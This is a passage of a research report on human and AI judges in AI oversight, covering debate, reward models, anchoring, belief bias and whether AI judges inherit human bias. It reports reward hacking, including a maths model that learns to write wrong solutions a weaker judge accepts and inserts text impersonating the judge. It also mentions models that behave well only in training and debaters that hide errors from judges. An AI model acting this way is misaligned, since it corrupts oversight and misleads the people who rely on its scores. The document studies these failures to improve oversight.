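# Human Judges and Human-like AI Judges in AI Oversight, and Whether an AI Judge Inherits Human Bias

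## Who gives the final verdict on an AI system's work

AI oversight is the checking of what an AI system produces, both during training and after release. Much of it depends on someone judging which of two answers is better, what score an essay deserves, or whether a long piece of work did what its user wanted. The developer then trains the system towards whatever scored well. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find that people make judgments at every stage, when they curate the training data, state the preferences a model learns from, audit the finished system and watch it at work. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point about current practice and warns that people working under time pressure make errors, which training then builds into the system.

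A judge is a person or model that compares or scores AI outputs. The final evaluator is the judge whose verdict no other judge reviews, so that verdict becomes the training signal or the decision.

### Why so many tasks need a judge

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when its correctness can be measured against a definite ground truth. For example, a program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or run code to see whether it works. Where the criteria are subjective, as with beauty or creativity, the reward has to come from human feedback, a model of people's preferences, or labels from a large language model (LLM).

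A program can check only part of many tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from a Google DeepMind safety team, call whatever a program cannot check "fuzzy." One of their examples is coding, which seems easy to check. A coding agent should write code that other programmers can maintain, and it should not subvert what the user meant in order to pass the tests, but passing the tests guarantees neither. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think nearly all tasks have some fuzzy part, and that writing quality and open-ended research are fuzzy throughout. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, more strictly defines hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks as those that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, so asking a person does not settle the matter either.

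### One verdict, from output to training signal

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the DeepMind post, describes an experiment in which a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on competition-style maths problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the simplest version, the model writes a solution, and a smaller and weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes on whether the final answer is correct. This judge sees the problem and the solution but not the hidden reasoning that led to it. It votes eight times, independently, and the reward is the share of votes in favour, so six favourable votes give a reward of 0.75. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rewarded solutions more likely, and the same judge assesses the next solution. No person reviews the verdict at any point in this loop,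 and the model in training receives only the reward, not the reasons for the votes.

The team chose maths because they could withhold the answer key from training and use it to check the model's answers. In a comparison run, an answer checker replaced the LLM judge and scored each solution 1 or 0. With the LLM judge, the reward kept climbing, but the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning high scores from a judge or reward model without doing the task well. On a fuzzy task, the same decline could go unnoticed because there would be no answer key to reveal it.

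A program can calculate the final score for an AI system's work, but the score still depends on a judge's decisions about individual criteria. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a rubric of weighted criteria for open-ended tasks. An LLM judge answers true or false to each criterion, and a program adds up the weights of those met and divides by the total of the positive weights. For example, a response that meets criteria weighing 3 and 1 but misses one weighing 2 scores 4/6, or about 0.67.

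### Four possible final evaluators

In the oldest arrangement, a person gives the final verdict. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how this works. A model produces text, code or actions, human raters say which outputs they prefer, and training uses those preferences. AI assistants may advise the raters, but a rater who makes the decision is still the final evaluator.

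A reward model is a model trained to predict the scores or preferences that people would give. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is about choosing the better of two websites built to the same request, trains one in the standard way. The model assigns each website a number, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between the numbers, a − b, into the probability that a person prefers the first: 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of one gives about 73%. Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, whether or not those choices were good. The model can then score websites that no person has looked at, and it is the final evaluator for those websites, even though it learned only from human verdicts.

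The same work also tests an LLM judge, a general language model that is instructed to judge but not specially trained on those human choices. It reads the request, the code of both websites and a record of how each one behaved in use, then picks the better website. This lets developers use the strongest model on the market without gathering data or paying to train their own. Human opinion still influences such a judge, because it learned language from text that people wrote and, in most cases, was trained on human ratings of other tasks.

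Lastly, a developer can prompt a model to act like a person. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) uses invented personas, one concerned with technical rigour, another with safety, another with creativity. Each persona scores an answer from 0 to 10 and writes a two-sentence analysis, and the mean score serves as a synthetic human preference. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) imitates real individuals instead. It shows the model examples of one evaluator's past judgments, along with the reasons the evaluator gave afterwards, and asks how that evaluator would judge something new. This improved on the unadapted judge by up to 9.9 percentage points. Records of how the evaluator had used the rating software, which are cheaper to collect, often made the simulation worse.

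Reward models and LLMs prompted to judge like people are both human-like evaluators, built to give the verdicts people would give. An LLM judge working from a rubric is usually meant to give the correct verdict. These goals differ only when people are wrong, and a human-like evaluator that repeats their mistake is then working as intended.

Sampura Research notes in *Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment* that most studies of oversight use LLMs in place of human judges, partly because this makes experiments cheaper and faster. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded the non-profit to improve judges by combining people with AI.

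### Debate, a way to help the judge

Any of these evaluators may face work that is too difficult to judge unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to have two AI systems argue against each other in front of the judge. The game has five steps:

1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
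4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each system to win as often as it can.

In an example from Irving and his co-authors, two AI systems debate where to go on vacation. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and if the first has no answer to that, Bali wins. The judge did not need to know anything about passport offices beforehand, and nobody had to go through the beaches, prices and weather, because a debate follows a single line of argument. Irving and his co-authors argue that if both debaters are strong,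 each will have picked its most promising line, so the result of one line is evidence about how the others would have gone.

Debate depends on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which should be tested in each setting. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge hears no opponent.

Debate leaves open who should judge. The 2018 proposal uses a human judge but, expecting human time to run short, suggests training a model to predict the human's verdict and letting it decide most debates. Kenton and his colleagues used an LLM judge from the start. The choice of judge may matter a good deal, because a debater trained against a judge learns whatever persuades that judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, describes debate as an amplifier that could strengthen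 a good judge's reasoning or a poor judge's prejudices.

### Bias, noise and cues

A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy every morning is biased. Averaging ten readings does not help, because they are all wrong in the same direction. This example comes from an essay by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, which Peter Attia MD's *How to make better decisions understanding bias vs noise* summarises. Noise is error that varies at random from one judgment to the next, and averaging reduces it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Kahneman gives the example of measuring a line several times with a very fine ruler and getting slightly different readings.

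The eight votes in the maths experiment guard against noise but not bias, because the same model, with the same leanings, casts all eight. Human verdicts used as training data have the same limitation. Irving and colleagues remark that a model trained on human answers cannot go beyond its data "except by removing unsystematic errors", that is, noise. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debate can overcome noise in people's answers by asking often enough, but has to find different questions to ask them where they are systematically wrong.

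Bias often enters through a cue, an irrelevant feature of the question or its presentation that shifts the verdict. The order of two answers is a well-known cue for LLM judges. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* therefore has the LLM evaluate each pair of websites twice, with the sides swapped, and averages the accuracy of the two passes. This precaution is easy because the cue is known and anyone can reverse it. Other cues are harder to remove, and adding judges does not help if the same cue biases them all in the same direction.

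### A used car and an asking price

Suppose a judge must rate a used car's value as "high" or "low", depending on whether it is worth more or less than a fixed amount. The judge sees the car's age, mileage and condition, along with an asking price. A coin toss sets that price high or low, so it carries no information about the car, unlike a real seller's price, which might reflect something the seller knows. If judges rate the same car "high" more often when they see the high price, the price has worked as a cue. The same test could use a research proposal with an arbitrary sum attached. This would be closer to the fuzzy work that AI judges have to assess, because a car eventually sells for something, while people may dispute a proposal's worth for years.

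Psychologists call this pull anchoring and have studied it for decades. In the classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was above or below a number that supposedly came from a wheel of fortune, and then asked for their best estimate. People who saw a high number guessed 45% on average, while those who saw a low number guessed 25%. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack stress in *Anchoring effect* that the effect appears even when the number is clearly uninformative.

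Anchoring also affects experts when they estimate prices. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, report an earlier study by Northcraft and Neale in which experienced estate agents inspected a house and valued it. Their estimates differed by more than $7,000, almost 10% of the house's value, depending on the listing price they had seen. In their own experiment, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years in the trade. The experimenter gave the year and mileage, let the expert inspect the car, and mentioned that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 German marks or, in other cases, about 5,000. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one, so both suggestions were only slightly outside that range.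 Half of the experts also had to give reasons against the suggested figure before making their own estimate, and this reduced the anchor's effect.

If a model learns to value cars from such verdicts, and the verdicts lean towards the asking price, the model may come to lean the same way. That would be bias inheritance, in which a model shows a bias because the human judgments or texts it learned from contained it. How much of the lean carries over depends partly on arithmetic, and researchers can test for the lean by assigning the asking prices at random.

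### Three positions, and where they part

Some researchers hold that people must keep the final say. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue in *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight* that a value is a human value only if humans hold it, so people have to confirm that a system respects it. Others hold that a model trained on human judgments can stand in for people wherever its verdicts match theirs closely enough. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect a general AI judge to give the individual verdicts, while people design the rules, audit the results and revise the procedure.

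People disagree about whether sufficiently accurate predictions of human verdicts would make human judges unnecessary. A commenter on the post by Bridgers and her co-authors argued that a committee of people reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system like any other, so an AI that could predict the committee accurately would not need to convene it. Bridgers replied that people must first check whether the predictions are accurate, and must keep checking because values change.

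A single attempt at a long task can also run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider it hopelessly impractical for people to judge work of that length quickly. Anyone who wants people to decide must therefore say which verdicts those people will give and what help they will have.

Some of the researchers who put the most weight on human understanding have doubts about human judges. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, who works on debate at Anthropic and New York University, wanted a person to fully understand why each answer that people rely on is correct. He also worried that human judging may have blind spots that no amount of training removes. If so, keeping a human judge keeps the blind spots, and a model that learns from that person's verdicts may acquire them too. The three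 positions most need evidence on whether a general AI judge would escape these blind spots, or would have picked them up from human writing and added some of its own.

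## The case for a human as the final judge

People who want a human to have the final say rarely want one to read every output. In a Google DeepMind post, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues accept that AI can do part of the rating. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the post, found that human and AI ratings together beat either alone. The group insists only that people give input "in some capacity" to confirm that a system acts on human values. The arguments for this view differ in how good human judgment must be for them to hold.

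### People as the source of human values

The definitional argument, as the post first framed it, was that people are by definition more accurate than any AI on questions about human values. The post added that these values keep changing, and that even an AI that predicts well in unfamiliar situations probably cannot work out what people want in completely new ones without asking them.

In the comments under the post, Charlie Steiner objected that this assumption is convenient for easy problems but fails on hard ones. People answer the same question differently in different contexts, so someone has to interpret their answers before acting on them. A person may also give an answer and then reject it when asked about it, perhaps preferring whatever some non-human process would conclude. If people were always accurate about their values, this would be a paradox, because the person would be right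 both to give the answer and to reject it.

Bridgers, replying for the authors, separated two senses of accuracy. Empirical accuracy is how well actual people state their values and turn them into decisions. It can be poor, and it varies with time pressure, expertise, incentives and who is asked. Definitional accuracy is the claim that a value is a human value only if humans hold it, and that an action is aligned with human values only if humans find it desirable. Bridgers conceded that "accuracy" might be misleading here and suggested saying instead that people are by definition the source of information about human values, however hard that information is to get. Steiner agreed with this.

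People can set a standard without applying it accurately, and the definitional argument supports only their role in setting it. Whether the used car with the random asking price is worth more than a fixed sum depends mostly on what buyers would pay, not on human values, so a judge who rates it "high" because of a coin toss has made a mistake. The worth of a research proposal depends partly on what people care about, such as how they weigh a small chance of a cure against a modest but certain gain, so people set that standard. But a reviewer who scores the same proposal higher because someone attached an arbitrary sum to it has misapplied their own standard.

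The definitional argument also rules out few actions. Under Bridgers's test, an action fails if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions for judging. People disagree so much that most proposals will have some supporter, and the test does not rank the actions that pass, as a training signal must. The best conditions are also hypothetical. A paid rater who has to judge forty answers in a morning does not work under them, and the definition of a human value does not make that rater's verdict final.

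Bridgers proposes bringing real conditions closer to the ideal with experts from different cultures, time for deliberation, incentives to reflect, and help from AI. One example is writing a constitution, a set of principles for an AI to follow. Carefully chosen and trained people first answer and discuss a series of questions. The AI turns their answers into a draft and works out how it would apply in various scenarios. The people then review the draft, and any objection may reveal a value the AI missed or an exception they forgot to mention. The AI revises the draft, but can also challenge criticisms that contradict what the same people said earlier, so that they have to think again. People make the final decision on whether the rules are reasonable, but this leaves open who applies them to the millions of outputs that follow.

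### Predicting the committee

Steiner summarized the proposal as taking inaccurate people and making them more accurate, and considered it doomed as a main plan. People are inconsistent even in settings that everyone would call neutral. Some may regard their snap judgments as an important part of being human and not want them trained away. People's conclusions also depend on what they happen to have read and how the arguments were framed, so it is doubtful that there is one accurate answer to recover. Steiner would rather have an AI learn a notion of human values that holds up despite this inconsistency and disagreement.

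The commenter Steiner argued that an AI able to predict a committee of people would not need to convene it. Steiner treats the committee as a function, Committee(time, proposal), which takes a date and a proposal and returns a verdict. The AI can calculate that verdict before it makes an important decision and use it as feedback. Steiner thinks a real meeting may even do harm, because an AI can manipulate people in a room more easily than it can manipulate a verdict built into its own decision logic.

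One of the authors' replies is that values change. This reply is incomplete, because Steiner's function takes the date as an input, so a good enough predictor would forecast the change too. Their better reply is that someone must first check the predictions. Bridgers argues that this requires some human input, though not necessarily the usual rating of single responses. If the check goes well, people can do less afterwards, but they would still need to keep checking, because the system may drift and an AI that can tell training from real use may behave well only in training. Bridgers accepts that human control has its own risks, but considers handing all control to the AI risky too.

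This verification argument requires more or less human judging depending on how the checking works. Suppose an AI predicts a committee's verdicts on 10,000 proposals. The committee then judges 100 of them, chosen at random, and agrees with the AI every time. This gives 95% confidence that the AI is wrong on fewer than about 3% of the proposals, or 300 of the 10,000. The committee has decided 100 cases and the AI is the final evaluator for the other 9,900, which is much closer to Steiner's picture than to a human judge for everything. An AI that could recognise the 100 cases in advance might predict honestly on those and not on others. Choosing the sample after the AI has committed to its predictions prevents this for the current batch, but not for proposals that arrive next year.

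Even a perfect match between the AI and the committee would not show that the committee judges well. If the committee's judgments lean towards whatever arbitrary sum is attached to a proposal, an AI that predicts them perfectly will have the same bias and still pass. The verification argument therefore needs people both to set the standard and to apply it well, at least on the cases in the sample. That is much easier than judging every case well, because a committee can spend a day on each of 100 proposals.

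Jain has since left DeepMind to co-found Sampura Research, and gives a more practical reason for involving people. In Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), he argues that a model is less likely to learn to evade its overseers if humans take part from the beginning. He also says he simply feels humans should have some oversight of how AI develops. He and his co-founder, Joshua Jacob, accept that AI may turn out to be the best judge of AI, but they object to assuming so at the outset.

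### Answers that a person has understood

DeepMind's oversight team now puts most of its effort into debate (Shah and Farquhar 2026, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*). The grounding argument also comes from debate research, and it concerns facts rather than values. Samuel Bowman made it in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2. He wanted to use language models to answer factual questions that no person could otherwise answer, such as which molecules might be worth developing into a drug for a new disease. Such an answer is of little use if nobody can tell whether to trust it. A deceptive AI also has less scope to act when people can reliably get true answers from it. Bowman therefore required that a person fully understand each answer, using the model as a tool and deferring to it as little as possible.

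This leads to an unusual rule for debates in which two AIs argue for two answers and the judge's stated confidence determines their rewards. The judge should stay at 50–50 unless one debater has given fully satisfactory evidence, even if one has been clearer, more cooperative and better at answering objections. Many debates will then end without a result, which Bowman accepts as long as the results that do emerge are correct. An audience member asked what would happen if both AIs were confidently wrong in the same way, so that neither raised the decisive objection. Bowman replied that the human has to check everything, including whether the evidence really comes from its stated source and whether the logic holds. A successful case would often come close to a proof, and he admitted that this makes the method slow and expensive.

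The original debate proposal asks the judge to understand much less. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose one AI states how many primes there are up to a million and how many are in the lower half of the range, which leaves the rest in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opposing AI says which. The first AI then has to split that half in the same way. After about twenty splits, a single number remains, and the judge only has to check some sums and decide whether that number is prime. The judge never understands why the total is correct, but trusts it because an able opponent with every reason to find a mistake could not find one. Bowman conceded that his own version does not work when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any person to follow, and that the 2018 proposal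 is aimed at such cases.

The grounding argument makes a person the final judge because others can trust what that person has checked and understood, not because people are the source of the truth about molecules or primes. The argument therefore depends entirely on people applying the standard accurately. It does not require a person to judge every case. Bowman said that a simulation of the judge should eventually work just as well, with the human judge available when someone wants the highest reliability.

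Some evidence suggests that people who appear to be checking a model are deferring to it. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone, and the participants described cross-examining it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) re-examined those data and found that, on the factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and his co-authors suggest that a much simpler strategy may explain part of the success, in which people answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise accept what the model says. This strategy works only while people know things that the model does not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. It also involves none of the understanding that Bowman wanted.

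### Belief bias and five possible remedies

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes rather than whether it follows from the premises. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds reasonable to many people, but the same reasoning would imply that dogs are flowers, since dogs need water too.

Irving and colleagues worried that this could make the honest side lose a debate without having made a mistake. One AI might open with a false claim that the judge already believes. The other might have a sound refutation, but a debate follows only one line of argument, and that line may rest on a premise that both AIs accept and the judge does not.

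Their theory is somewhat reassuring because it does not require a brilliant judge. When they replace the human with a fast algorithm for checking statements, debate with perfect play on both sides can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. From this they conclude that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits debate. They do not know whether people are above that threshold, and they propose five remedies in case people are not.

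One option is to let several randomly chosen people vote. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 65% of the time. If a common false belief means that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 35% of the time. Voting helps on questions where most people lean towards the truth and hurts where belief bias is strong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that majority votes taken after people had read a debate were right 62.5% of the time. Individual judges in the same pool of data were right about 61% of the time, so the vote added little.

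People also differ in how well they judge, and a developer who could identify the better judges could give their judgments more weight. Irving and colleagues mention a 1997 study by Stanovich and West, in which measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted who would show belief bias. In a 1999 study, Torrens found that people who were good at thinking up alternative versions of a problem's premises showed less of this bias. Another suggestion is to compare each judge with a stronger signal, such as a majority vote, but this would penalize a judge who is right when most people share a false belief. A weighted vote did best of the procedures that Carro and colleagues tried with people, at 65.3%, although its weights did not come from any test of judging skill.

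The circumstances of judging may matter as well. The research available to Irving and colleagues in 2018 was mixed. Kahan found that people score higher on science tests when the instructions direct them to what is known and away from what they believe. Two studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, and a third did not. Goel and Vartanian found, surprisingly, that strong negative emotions reduced belief bias. Help from AI can also improve or worsen human judgment. In DeepMind's fact-checking work, Shah and Farquhar report, evidence gathered by an AI helped human raters a lot, but also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy.

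This remedy resembles Bridgers's appeal to the best conditions for judging, and Steiner's objection applies to it more strongly on some questions than others. Researchers know the right answers to a logic puzzle or a science test, so they can test which conditions make people more accurate. They can't do the same for human values, because nobody has an answer key. Even if anger made people judge arguments more logically, it would not follow that angry people are the best guides to what humanity wants.

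A more modest remedy is to find out which questions people cannot judge with confidence, and not to rely on their verdicts on those questions. Bowman's 50–50 rule does this one debate at a time. Carro and colleagues tested a version of it by keeping only the verdicts of people who said they were at least 85% confident. This raised accuracy from about 61% to 75%, but discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts. Confidence can also grow for bad reasons, as in one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, where people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

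The remaining possibility is to teach people to judge better, or to let them improve with practice. Bowman placed most of his hope in this. But he reported in his talk that after a training effort of several months, the human judges in one experiment still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

Judges would also have to improve faster than the debaters learn to exploit them. Irving and colleagues expect that the best debaters would try to change the judge's belief bias, which helps if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and does damage otherwise. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that slanted rhetoric moves human judges towards whichever side uses it. An audience member asked Bowman whether training would teach debaters to hide their errors where people do not look, and he said the worry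 was real. He expected to use debate mainly for checking safety, with a small group of heavily trained judges, and he thought a careful judge who loses to the same fallacy often enough would probably stop falling for it. If some flaws in human reasoning are too deep for that, he said, "then none of this works", and science and democracy are probably in trouble too.

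## The case for a model trained on human judgments

Careful human judging is slow. If training an AI system takes a million debates, and a person needs ten minutes to read and judge each one, the judging would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. People would have to do it all again for the next version of the system. Irving and colleagues therefore wanted a reward model, trained to predict the human verdict, to judge most debates.

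### Why a predictor could take over most verdicts

A shortage of human time justifies using a model trained to predict human judgments only if the model judges well. Irving and his co-authors assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. If so, the model can be less capable than the debaters and needs less training data than they do. Developers can also measure how closely its judgments match people's by showing both the same debate.

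In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described training one system to read a transcript and predict which debater a person would name as the winner, then training another to win debates judged by the first. After training, the predictor can judge a thousand debates on a single question to show which answer tends to win, much as a Go program plays out many games from one position. Someone who cares about the question can still judge a few of those debates to find out why an answer wins.

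Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, considered imitating human judges easier than the original problem. On the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that judging part of a transcript is a fairly contained task, and that human verdicts are direct examples of what the model should produce. No such examples exist for a question that no person can answer.

### Learning scores from choices

A language model normally ends in a layer that gives a number to every token it could write next. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) explains that developers make a reward model by replacing that layer with one that gives a single number, the score. People usually choose between options rather than score them. The Bradley–Terry formula, 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), gives the probability that they choose an option with score a over one with score b, and developers fit this logistic function to the choices by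 maximum likelihood.

Suppose ten people compare A with B, and seven choose A. If the formula gives A a probability p, the probability of those ten choices is p⁷ × (1 − p)³.

| Gap a − b | P(A preferred) | Probability of the ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0010 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.0022 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.0007 |

Maximum likelihood sets the gap at 0.85, the value that makes the ten choices most probable. This is the natural logarithm of 7/3, and it reproduces the 70% exactly. If six people out of ten prefer B to C, the gap between B and C is 0.41. The gap between A and C is then about 1.25, so the formula predicts that 78% of people would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them.

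A real reward model cannot set each score separately, because it calculates all of them from text with the same internal weights. Each human choice shifts those weights a little, and a choice to which the model gave a low probability shifts them more. If the model gave the chosen answer a probability of 90%, the push to widen the gap between the two answers' scores is proportional to 0.1. If it gave 10%, the push is proportional to 0.9. Sharing weights lets the model score text that nobody has judged, but a bias common to many human choices can also spread to those scores.

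The formula does not account for whether people chose well. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* exploited this by reversing the labels on its training pairs, so the usual training objective favoured a higher score for the harmful response.

### Does judging stay easier than debating?

*The Future of Facts* (2026) collects several good reasons to expect checking work to be easier than producing it. People recognise a name on a list more easily than they recall it. Many computational problems have solutions that are much easier to check than to find. Language models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own even when they can't write that well themselves.

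*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to very hard maths problems step by step. Each model agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than it had got right, and the paper concludes that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the system it checks. But a checker that approved every step would agree with the annotators exactly as often as the steps were correct, so the result shows that all three models did better than approving everything, not that they are reliable.

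The advantage is smaller on some other tests. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that picking the right answer from a list was much easier for models than producing one, but that judging each option separately as true or false was almost as hard as producing one. This seems to favour learning from comparisons. But when Kenton and colleagues had their maths judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one, the model being trained learned to fool it faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

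Stronger systems also make mistakes that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared two now-old models as checkers, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. When stronger models wrote the answers, both checkers rejected fewer of the wrong ones, and GPT-4o lost much of its advantage. Developers therefore cannot count on a larger judge to catch these mistakes.

Those checkers worked without an opponent to point out errors, whereas Irving's assumption is about judging debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges weaker than the debaters on programming problems and logic puzzles. One judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, while the debating model could solve 62.5%. Adding a critic still improved that judge's verdicts by 14 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect answers equally. This supports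 the idea that a judge can be much less able than the debaters.

But the critic helped in only three of the five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and his co-authors acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also cite a study by Engels and others in which every oversight method tested, including debate, succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

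Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he worried about a bootstrapping problem. If a judge needs human-level ability, developers must align a human-level judge before they can use it to align anything else. He hoped that judging would require less ability, because checking whether one statement is consistent with the next is easier than carrying out a long process of reasoning. This is plausible for a proof but less so for a research proposal, where the judge may accept every statement and still have to decide how much each one matters.

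### Agreement on debates chosen to fool the judge

Comparing the predictor with people shows how often their verdicts match on the sampled debates, but training changes the debates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model that predicts well on the original data may do badly on the trained system's outputs, some of which may have been rare or absent when people gave their verdicts.

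*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a small case in which the reward model overrates an output that appears only 2% of the time. In a version with simpler numbers, 98% of answers are ordinary, and both people and the reward model score them 0.5. The other 2% are tricks, which people would score 0.1 but the reward model scores 0.9. Training multiplies each answer's frequency by e^(score/λ), then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%. A smaller λ means stronger training.

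Before training, the predictor was right on 98% of answers. With λ at 0.1, training multiplies the ratio of tricks to ordinary answers by e⁴, or about 55, which raises the tricks' share from 2% to 53%. The average score the predictor gives rises from 0.51 to 0.71, while the average score people would give falls from 0.49 to 0.29.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes how Gao and others found a similar gap in real models. They optimised models against one reward model and also scored the results with a reference model that was not used in training. The two scores diverged in all their settings.

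In their first experiment, Irving and his co-authors saw how optimisation changes a judge's errors. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. They trained it on randomly chosen pixels, and from such pixels it named the right digit 59.4% of the time, with errors scattered over many digits. Then two AI debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate helped a great deal, and the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. But the lies that still succeeded were concentrated on eights and nines. A five could easily pass for an eight, probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest one could not show a gap where an eight would have a stroke. The judge's overall accuracy on random pixels did not reveal this weakness.

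In the maths experiment, Kenton and his colleagues found that the model trained without a critic began to insert remarks that impersonated the judge into its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. This judge was a prompted LLM that had not learned from human verdicts on the task, but the same pressure acts on any fixed judge.

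Developers can respond by updating the predictor. Barnes expected them to collect new human verdicts as the debates changed and retrain the predictor on those. In the example with the tricks, someone who checked 100 answers before training would find two tricks on average, and would have a 13% chance of finding none. After training, the same check would find about 53. The match test is therefore much more informative when people repeatedly run it on the system's current output. It still cannot reveal an argument that fools both the predictor and the people. Kenton and his colleagues think debate is more likely to keep up than repeated updates, because it uses the system's own growing ability to help the judge.

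The test also has to cover whole debates, not just the questions, because a stand-in that agrees with people before they read a debate may disagree with them afterwards. Carro and colleagues found that people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, whereas weaker language models showed no comparable gain in most settings.

### Snap verdicts and considered ones

A person's quick judgment can differ from the one they reach after careful thought, so a model could be trained to copy either. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) distinguish fast judgments, made in about 30 seconds or less, from slow ones that involve research, calculation or discussion. For example, a student may like a video lecture after half a minute, then discover after hours of checking sources that it is full of mistakes. Evans and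 colleagues argue that imitating human decisions is a promising route to safe AI only if the system imitates the slow judgments.

Training needs many slow judgments, which are expensive to collect. The team therefore collected a few slow judgments and many fast ones, hoping the fast ones would help predict the slow ones. They gathered about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Some questions asked for rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Participants gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and could revise it again during the three minutes after that. Other questions asked whether a politician's statement was true, and participants had up to eight minutes and could use a search engine.

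Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the team expected, and the team could hardly distinguish differences between people from noise. It concluded that its dataset was unlikely to be a good test of the idea. The experiment leaves developers without evidence that they can use fast judgments to predict slow ones, though it does not rule this out.

Ideally, Irving would like to know what a person would conclude after thinking for a very long time and hearing every relevant counterargument, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Nobody can collect that judgment directly. To show why such reflection matters, he described an experiment in which employers received identical résumés and called applicants with white-sounding names more often than those with black-sounding names. A model trained to predict those employers' immediate choices would learn the same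 preference. If a debater first told the employer to ignore the name and look at the applicant's experience, the employer might choose differently, and a model trained on that later choice would learn a better preference.

### When an honest verdict is a poor training signal

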